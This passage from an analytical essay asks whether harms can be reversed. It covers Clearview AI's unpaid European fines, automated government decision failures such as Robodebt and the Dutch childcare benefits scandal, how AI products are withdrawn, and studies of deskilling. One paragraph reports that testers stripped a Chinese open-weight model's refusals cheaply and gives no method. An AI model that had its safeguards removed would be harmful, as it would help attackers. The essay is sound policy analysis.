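Clearview kept growing while regulators were penalising it. In May 2022 the British regulator fined it £7,552,800 and, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Greece fined it €20 million in July 2022. Fortune (2024) reported a Dutch fine of €30.5 million in September 2024, along with a ban on using Clearview in the Netherlands. European penalties totalled roughly €100 million. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon, found that Clearview had paid none of this and apparently had not deleted the data either. Clearview had told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted something, which is hard to reconcile with its position that European law doesn't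 apply to it. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* describes the fines as still unpaid when the Austrian group noyb filed that complaint in October 2025.

Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect a European fine. Greek diplomats tried to hand over the decision through their New York consulate, but nobody came to receive it. "We don't expect to get the payment," a Greek official told Solomon.

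Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that the company cannot delete French residents because no one can tell from a photo whether somebody lives in France. That is a fair objection to deleting a whole country's residents, but Clearview should be able to delete a person who asks, because its product is finding every picture of a given face. It already runs opt-outs for residents of some American states whose laws require them. However, if the company goes on collecting photos, it can keep someone out only by recognising their face the next time, so it presumably has to store a template of the face of the person who wanted to be forgotten.

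Britain is the only country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. It won in 2023 but lost in October 2025, when a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law covers its work (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026. Clearview argued that work for foreign governments falls outside British law (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). It also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). If so, deletion is technically possible, and the obstacle is the damage to Clearview's business.

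American courts have been no quicker to stop the collection. A proposed class settlement would have given the people in Clearview's database the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation, with no new limits on scraping. Two objectors complained that this tied the victims' compensation to the growth of the business they had sued over. Hamilton and two other judges rejected the settlement in July 2026 for a different reason, which was that nobody had separately represented the people who were to get the smallest shares. They saw no inherent problem in a settlement that let Clearview keep scraping. Companies also face smaller potential damages than before. Illinois has the strongest biometric privacy law of the states involved, and Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*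 (2026) reports a ruling that limits each person to one recovery, however often a company scanned them, even in cases already under way when the law changed.

Limits on who can use Clearview's database have worked better than fines. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union closed it to nearly all private buyers, so a shop can no longer use it to identify people on its cameras. The Dutch regulator has threatened Dutch organisations that use it. But police searches doubled in a year to 2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Cushing and Masnick's *clearview* discusses a leaked document that lists face recognition and smartphone location data among the tools available to US immigration officers.

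### Facebook's deletion and what the GDPR changed

Facebook gave up far more than any regulator has made Clearview give up. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut down the system that recognised faces in users' photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Facebook had assets, customers and a reputation that legal action could harm, and earlier that year a court had approved a $650 million settlement over those templates.

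Meta did delete the templates, but the deletion was easy to reverse because Meta kept the photos and the skill to analyse them, which is all anyone needs to compute the templates again. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to let people back into locked accounts. Meta said it would delete the facial data after each comparison. This use is much narrower than the old one. The deletion therefore led to a three-year pause and a smaller system, though only law or public pressure keeps the system small.

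The GDPR noticeably reduced the collection and storage of data but came nowhere near stopping them. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that a firm tracking visitors to travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers once the law applied, though it could track the remaining consumers for longer. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to comparable American firms. Some effects faded. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites dropped 15% of their outside technology suppliers at first but were back to the old number by the end of 2018.

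### Old records and new ones

Exposure in ten years will depend on both the *stock* of data that others already hold and the *flow* of new data. For many kinds of data, it will depend mostly on the flow. People who say it is too late to recover privacy are usually thinking of the stock.

Suppose old records lose half their usefulness every five years, because people move house, change jobs and take up new habits. Set today's exposure at 100, and let new collection add 20 a year, spread evenly. With a yearly flow F, exposure after t years is

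100 × 2^(−t/5) + 7.21 × F × (1 − 2^(−t/5))

where 7.21 is five years divided by the natural logarithm of 2. After ten years the old records have halved twice.

| What happens | Exposure from today's records | Exposure from later records | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection stops today | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Collection stops in five years | 25 | 36 | 61 |
| Collection falls by half today | 25 | 54 | 79 |
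| Holders delete everything today but keep collecting | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Collection continues | 25 | 108 | 133 |

Stopping collection now removes 81% of the exposure expected in ten years, while deleting all the data already held removes 19%. Stopping five years from now removes less, but still more than half. If collection fell by a quarter, about as much as Demirer and colleagues found for storage, exposure in ten years would be 106. If collection continues unchanged, exposure eventually settles at about 144, however much data was held at the start.

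The five-year figure is invented, and the real rate varies widely between types of record. A record of where someone was on a given day may be useless within a month to anyone but a stalker or a prosecutor, while other records hardly age. Of the four facts in the test by Hu and colleagues, a postcode changes when someone moves, a social insurance number seldom changes, and birth year and blood type never do. Genomes, fingerprints and past diagnoses don't age either. With no ageing, the example gives 100 after ten years if collection stops and 300 if it continues. That overstates the benefit of stopping for people already in the database, because a second copy of the same genome reveals almost nothing new. Stopping mainly helps people who are not yet in it, many of them children.

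Old data can become more useful as tools improve. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could follow a face match with automated research on the person's background and associates. A holiday photo from 2015 would then reveal more about someone in 2027 than it did when Clearview copied it, which is a reason to restrict searches as well as collection.

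### Which losses people can repair

| Kind of data | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, card numbers | Repairable | The owner can replace them |
| Location, purchases, browsing | Repairable over years, if collection stops | Most old records lose their value |
| Face templates | Containable | The face stays the same, but people can restrict searches |
| Details in a model its developer controls | Containable now, repairable at the next training run | The developer can filter answers and leave the data out next time |
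| Details memorised by an open-weights model | Permanent in existing copies | Nobody can recall or repair the copies |
| Genomes, medical histories | Containable while few hold them, permanent once copies spread | They don't age, and genomes also expose relatives |

The conclusion that people can regain facial privacy is the most open to dispute. It assumes that governments will restrict a tool their own police like using, and Clearview's record in Europe shows how hard it is to enforce the law against a company based abroad. A resident of Athens may reasonably regard the loss as permanent for now, but a treaty or an American statute could give her the means she lacks to enforce her privacy rights in New York.

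People can limit some of the harm from exposed information even if it can never be made secret again. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers and health insurers to use a person's genetic information against them, however they obtained it, but it does not cover life insurance.

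## Checking whether harm from automated government decisions can be undone

To undo the harm from a faulty automated decision system, a government has to withdraw the system, compensate the people it harmed and repair the damage done to their lives in the meantime. Officials can cancel a debt, restore a benefit or raise a grade even when nobody can recall the data behind the decision, so this harm looks easier to undo than lost privacy. Governments have taken anything from four days to several years to withdraw such systems. Compensation has usually taken much longer, and for some victims no repair is possible.

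The best-documented failures involved software much simpler than today's frontier models. One of the worst, in Australia, used little more than division and subtraction. These cases are still useful evidence about AI because budgets, contracts and managers kept the systems running, and an agency that buys better software will still have all three.

### How a system becomes hard to remove

An agency usually automates to save money, and much of the saving comes from employing fewer people. After a few years, the staff who could do the work by hand have left. Michigan's unemployment agency laid off about 400 workers, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in 2013. When the state later reviewed some 22,000 fraud findings that no human had checked, it found that 93% were wrong. Michigan stopped using the system for fraud findings in 2015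 and went back to human assessment, so an agency can rebuild its ability to do the work by hand, though doing so costs money.

Contracts also make it expensive to abandon an automated system. In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to run its welfare applications, and around 1,500 state employees moved to a contractor. Thousands of people lost food stamps, health cover or other benefits. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contract bound the state even though the system did not work as promised. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009 anyway, and fought IBM in court for roughly a decade.

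A company that supplies a decision system may keep its method secret. Los Angeles County tested a risk score for child welfare and dropped it because officials couldn't see how the variables affected a family's score. If an agency questions its scores only after its experienced caseworkers have left, it may have nobody who can recognize a bad one.

The reversed burden of proof probably does the most to hide a failure. In Michigan and Australia, people accused of having been overpaid had to prove that they had not been. The agencies therefore counted people who had lost their payslips, moved house or were too ill to reply as owing money. The fewer people who replied, the more successful the system looked in the agencies' accounts.

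### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, withdrawing the software would not have been enough to end the harm. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Until 2018, one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspects for using the same childminding agency.

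The model helped decide whom officials examined, but a legal rule ruined the families. The authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had failed to pay even a small part of the childcare costs could have to return the whole year's benefit, and the highest administrative court agreed. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo in March 2017 that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on it. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the authority that August, but the court did not abandon the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, and the authority stopped using the model in 2020. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and it resigned a few weeks later.

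By February 2026 Palmen was the state secretary responsible for repairing the harm, and she signed the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation. According to the report, the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 applicants as victims by the end of 2025. Parents get back the amount they wrongly lost plus 25%, and €500 for every half-year their problems lasted, with a minimum of €30,000 in total. They receive about €40,400 on average. Payments had passed €1.7 billion, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

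By December 2021 the government had finished only 5,333 full assessments for 49,491 applicants, and it needed four more years to reach nearly everyone. But a faster scheme would have missed many victims. About 14,740 parents, a third of those eventually recognised, had failed an initial quick check and qualified only after an official examined their files in detail and heard their account. Some 8,700 objections were still open at the end of 2025. The government now aims to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027, more than ten years after Palmen's memo.

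### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. To make the two comparable, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The software would divide A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and get A$1,000, so she would appear to have hidden that much in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded money back from people who couldn't prove such figures wrong. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find payslips more than five years old.

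The government was first warned in November 2014, when the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A pilot still began in April 2015. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. It was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

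Officials had several later chances to stop. They paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman cleared it in April and they resumed. Lawyers from an outside firm concluded in an August 2018 draft that averaging was impermissible, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, but the scheme continued. It ended in November 2019, after the government's most senior legal adviser also found against it.

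Some of this delay was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither to prosecutors because criminal courts could not use key admissions they had made to it. An honest account to the Ombudsman in early 2017 might have ended Robodebt more than two years sooner, though officials who ignored the 2018 advice might have ignored the Ombudsman too.

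The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. Victims also shared about A$112 million in 2022, and Beach approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, after a public inquiry uncovered evidence that their lawyers had not seen. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected to go out between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who want an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, more than thirteen years after the first legal warning.

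### England's exam grades

After the British government cancelled school exams in March 2020, teachers in England predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then set grades with an algorithm that mostly didn't use the predictions. It took each school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the new pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in chemistry, its best chemistry pupil was unlikely to get one. Ofqual relied more on teachers' predictions for very small classes, where the statistics were unreliable. Those predictions were generally generous, and private schools had more small classes.

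A House of Commons committee warned in July 2020 that Ofqual's grading method could disadvantage some groups, and asked the regulator to publish the details. Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the grades (roughly 280,000) were lower than teachers had predicted. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the grading algorithm and let pupils keep either its grade or their teachers' grade, whichever was higher.

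Nobody had lost money, and the grades were corrected after four days, but by then universities had already turned pupils away and filled places. UCAS, the admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 pupils who had lost their first choice now had the grades for it. Universities took many of them and asked others to wait a year. The correction also made it harder to compare pupils from different years, because the share of A-levels at the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38%.

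### Why one reversal took days and the others years

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | England's exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2013 to 2020 (risk model) | July 2015 to November 2019 | 13 to 17 August 2020 |
| People affected | 43,753 recognised parents, plus their families | About 433,000 | Pupils with about 280,000 lowered grades |
| Money demanded | Often tens of thousands of euros per family | A$1.763 billion | None |
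| Early warning | March 2017 | November 2014 | July 2020 |
| Stop | October 2019 (legal rule), 2020 (model) | November 2019 | 17 August 2020 |
| Redress | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | Refunds, then A$112 million and A$475 million | Higher of the two grades |

English ministers were no better than Australian ones at heeding warnings before launch, and they acted quickly only once the results were out. All pupils received their grades on the same morning, and schools could immediately compare them with their own predictions, so the scale of the problem was national news within hours. Robodebt letters reached people separately, and each recipient had good reason to suspect that the mistake was their own.

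Ministers in England also had a replacement ready in the grades that teachers had already submitted, and the university term was weeks away. Dropping the algorithm cost the Treasury little, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up savings the government had already budgeted for.

A more cynical explanation, probably partly right, is that A-level pupils have parents who vote and complain, while governments can safely ignore people on benefits. But a later Dutch case suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to choose students for fraud checks, and disproportionately chose those with a migration background. Students are not especially powerless, yet the profile stayed in use all that time, perhaps because each student saw only their own case. In November 2024 the government promised to return about €61 million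 to more than 10,000 students.

Courts can expose scattered errors only if other people learn of the rulings. Beach notes that an Australian tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the Robodebt scheme was running. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended publishing significant rulings such as these and making sure that senior officials see them.

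### How often governments reverse such systems

Three famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often reversal happens. Redden and colleagues, at the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff, made the best-known attempt to collect more. In 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites. They found 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, 33 of them in North America. They then studied 12 cases closely and interviewed 23 people.

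The figure of 61 overstates the number of reversals. In 18 cases, the authorities banned or suspended a technology in advance, mostly face recognition. Another three systems never got past development, and nine ended after a trial. Only 31 were in real use when the agency stopped them, as Robodebt was.

Reasons for stopping often overlapped. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 of the 61 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Concern inside government about privacy, fairness or bias was a factor in only 13. Agencies therefore seem more likely to drop a system because it doesn't work than because it is unfair, though a system that accuses the wrong people is both ineffective and unfair.

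Redden and colleagues can't calculate a rate of reversal, because nobody knows how many systems were running. Thirty-one cancellations would be 31% of the total if governments had 100 comparable systems in use, but about 1% if they had 3,000. The researchers acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and they call for public registers of automated systems, which would supply the missing total. Agencies also seldom tell journalists when they switch off a disappointing program, so the real number of cancellations must be higher than 61.

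The way Redden and colleagues found their cases also affects the reasons they report for cancellation, because a search of the news for cancelled systems will often find ones that news coverage helped to end. The legal results need even more care. Of the ten legal challenges they found, eight succeeded, one was still pending, and one ended when the agency withdrew the system before a ruling. These figures can't show how likely a lawsuit is to succeed, because the study covered only cancelled systems and a failed challenge usually leaves the system running.

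The study is still very useful for assessing the claim that it is too late, because it provides 31 counterexamples to the idea that governments cannot remove automated systems once they depend on them. Such removals may well be rare, however.

### What compensation leaves out

Refunding a wrongful debt doesn't undo the harm people suffered from going without the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) treats that harm as a separate loss. Robodebt victims can claim for further financial loss, for distress (up to A$20,000) and for physical or psychiatric injury (up to A$50,000). People who were close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach found many documented deaths connected to the scheme, and said of the suffering that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

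About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. After A$35 million of the A$475 million goes to the company that financed the lawsuit, an equal split would give each of them around A$3,500, though the actual sums will vary a great deal. Most of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts have evidently not registered, and the deadline has passed. Many may have had little to claim. Others may have ignored the notice, which came from Services Australia, the successor to the department that had sent them false debts.

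Dutch families have received far more on average, partly because they had lost more and partly because the government chose a high minimum payment. A flat sum is quick and spares people from proving their losses, but it is too small for the families who lost the most. Some of them are still waiting for a decision on additional damage. The Dutch government concedes, in a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, that for some parents and children no amount of money can fully make up for its mistakes.

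Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 2,000 children of victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal outside their homes since 2015. When it compared the victims with similar families, it found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely. A comparison of averages can't rule out that debt broke up particular families, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all 2,000 placements to the scandal, as some critics do.

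Some future harm is already locked in, even though the system that caused it has been gone for years. A man who lost his home in 2016 and his health in 2017 may be poorer and sicker in 2030 than he would otherwise have been, and a payment in 2028 will prevent only part of that. The point at which harm becomes irreversible differs for each victim and can come within months of the first letter. Stopping a system early therefore does more good than compensating people generously afterwards.

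### Old systems under new rules

Australia has already had another, smaller failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024, through an automated system that enforces job-search rules. Parliament had changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances first, but the process continued without that step. The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

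European courts have made it harder for an agency to avoid limits on automated decisions by having a human merely approve the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The GDPR restricts such decisions, although national laws can authorise them. Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows software alone to make important decisions in more circumstances, provided that people can contest the result and ask for a human to look at it. This safeguard again depends on the person who receives the letter challenging the decision.

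The EU's AI Act requires the agency to do more of the work. It classes AI as high-risk if public bodies use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, or if schools use it to evaluate what pupils have learned. A public body will have to assess how such a system affects people's rights before first using it. It will also have to appoint competent staff to oversee the system, inform the people the system makes decisions about, and register its use. Redden and colleagues had asked for much the same requirements.

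Most of these duties do not apply yet. A ban on some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and education. Public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in service by December 2027 comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. That deadline is three years and eight months after December 2026, which is nearly as long as Robodebt ran.

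The Act might not cover a European version of Robodebt, even after 2030. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's method of dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. The Dutch risk model, which learned from data, would very probably count as AI. Ofqual's algorithm is harder to classify, because the European Commission's guidance also excludes some simple statistical methods. Victims of the simplest systems would have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law. In Australia, it took more than four years to stop Robodebt through administrative law.

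## Checking whether dependence on AI products can be reversed

A government can stop using a decision system because it controls its own officials, but nobody has that kind of control over the AI products that companies and individuals use. Whether they can give up a product depends mostly on who holds copies of the model and whether anyone can still do the work without it.

### What can be withdrawn

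A hosted service is the easiest AI product to withdraw, because it runs on the developer's own computers. At the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it four weeks later. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Some of the recovery may have come from people getting around the block. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so a block today would probably be much more disruptive.

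Users' attachment to an AI product can make it difficult to withdraw, even when withdrawal is technically easy. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

A company that has built an AI model into its work can replace the model, but has to pay for the change. The best recent evidence comes from a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, published jointly by the House committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Airbnb told the investigators that it uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the customised models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise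 roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reported the committees' warning that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The two Republican chairmen base this on Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In their foreword, they write only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". The warning of several years is therefore a forecast of what happens if adoption continues, and the comparison with Huawei is loose because replacing a language model does not require replacing physical network equipment.

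DoorDash, which had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, gave the committees a more specific estimate. It said that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had an obvious reason to play down its dependence to the investigators, but the estimate is plausible. Most language models take in text and return text, so a company can swap in another and spend its time testing and adapting it.

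A company has to know which AI model it is using before it can plan to replace it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Until then, Cursor's customers could hardly have planned to replace it.

Nobody can recall open weights, so a company that replaces them ends only its own dependence. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, the many other copies would still work. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over a year.

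The committees also say the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Testers cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Anyone with a copy of the model can do the same, whatever Zhipu or the Chinese government decides later, which is also an obstacle to any ban on AI.

Publishing a model makes the ability to misuse it permanent, but how much harm follows still depends on what other people do. Software companies can fix the flaws that a 2026 model can exploit, so the model should become less useful to criminals over time, except against hospitals and water companies that never update their systems. Nobody can update the human body in the same way, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

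That permanence also protects users if the supplier cuts off access. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Beijing could withhold new models, but Airbnb could keep running the copy it has.

| Form of deployment | Who can withdraw it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer, or a regulator with power over it | Hours or days |
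| Model inside a company's own systems | The company | From almost no time to about six months, by DoorDash's estimate |
| Work that few people can still do unaided | An employer who retrains or rehires staff | Months or years, depending on the skill |
| Published open weights | Nobody | Never |

The row on skill is the least certain. Michigan's unemployment agency returned to human assessment after laying off a third of its staff, but it did so within a few years, while former caseworkers were still available.

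### Doctors who searched less carefully

The most cited evidence that people lose skill by delegating to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI help.

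The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. It covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063.

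Critics mostly accept the numbers but doubt the explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the task, which is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

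A later Norwegian trial provides the comparison most relevant to reversibility. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
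|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The Polish drop may therefore come from a habit of waiting for the computer's marks, which fades some time after doctors stop using AI.

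That is the most natural way to reconcile the two results, but the Norwegian trial was too small to prove it. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

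All 32 doctors in these two studies had first learned to search without AI. A trainee who has always had the marks on the screen has no old habit to return to, and neither study tested how such a trainee would do alone. Hospitals could still adopt van de Sande and colleagues' proposal of regular sessions with the AI switched off before this is known, because it would cost little.

### The enrichment paradox

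*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) makes a much stronger claim than the colonoscopy studies. In its mathematical model, a better AI can make human skill collapse almost permanently. The name comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

In the model, H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work people delegate to AI. Skill changes over time as follows:

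dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, at rate α. It is multiplied by 1 − D because people learn only from work they still do themselves, and by H + ε because they learn in proportion to what they already know, with ε a small allowance (0.01) for learning from scratch. The factor 1 − H slows learning near mastery. The second part is forgetting, which has rate β and grows with delegation.

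Low skill slows relearning because the learning rate is multiplied by H + ε, where H is skill and ε is 0.01. With no delegation, someone at H = 0.5 learns at a rate of 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255 times α. Someone with no skill (H = 0) learns at only 0.01 times α, about 25 times more slowly.

Delegation changes too:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

K is the AI's ability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ sets how strongly they respond) and when others delegate (δ is the strength of social pressure). People who delegate practise less and get worse, so the AI looks better by comparison and they delegate more. As long as K is below 1, the model has two stable end states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Which one people reach depends on where they start.

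Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with some random variation, at different levels of K. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They call the steepest part of this fall, at about 0.85, the critical threshold. It comes from random variation that pushes people over the line between the two end states, and isn't a constant of the equations, in which full skill stays stable until K reaches 1. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.80, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them, which probably helps explain where the threshold falls.

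The claim of very slow recovery is the part that matters for whether it is too late, and it is the weakest part of the paper. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries" of practice to recover. In the appendix they say that going from no skill to half takes about 2,000 time units, even with all AI removed. At their standard learning rate of 0.05, skill at first grows by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per unit, and 1 divided by 0.0005 is 2,000. But this treats learning as if it never sped up, and even then 2,000 units would bring back the whole skill, not half of it. In their own equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving it gives the time to reach half skill:

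t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 92

Elsewhere the paper reports 77.8 units, almost exactly what the equation gives for people who start with 1% of the skill instead of none. The paper's claim that recovery is "orders of magnitude" slower than the loss is also wrong. At the forgetting rates used in its simulations, 0.01 to 0.10, a fully delegated skill takes 46 to 460 units to fall to 1%.

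A defender could reply that these simulations don't fix the length of a unit of time, and that the learning rate may be lower than 0.05. When Park and colleagues fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, they got 0.013, which gives about 350 units, presumably years. That would justify "centuries", but it would also mean that children who start with no mathematics need 350 years to learn half of it. Real children need about a decade, because adults who know mathematics teach them.

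So the result depends heavily on ε, which represents everything that helps people learn a skill they don't have. When Park and colleagues raise it from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time falls from 77.8 units to 28. Skill would become nearly irrecoverable only if the teachers, manuals and last practitioners disappeared as well. Park and colleagues rightly recommend protecting training programmes and apprenticeships.

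The result also depends on the assumption that people delegate whenever the AI is better. People still study chess and play it extremely well, even though computers have beaten the best humans since the 1990s. But they play for pleasure, which is rarely why people do work such as processing insurance claims. In the model, requiring people to do some tasks without AI would help, but less than the headline figure suggests. At K = 0.90, requiring this for 20% of tasks leaves them with 92% more skill than otherwise, but that means a skill level of 0.31 instead of 0.16.

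Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate in each of four fields to match a single observed decline, including the Polish one, so the match can't confirm the model. They say that the threshold is a hypothesis and that existing data support only the rates of decay. By their measure, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023. If the threshold applied to real professions, unaided skill should by now be falling steeply in some of them, which could be tested. They also cite an encouraging school experiment. Students who used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others once they had to work alone, but students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no loss.

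### Institutions that stop needing people

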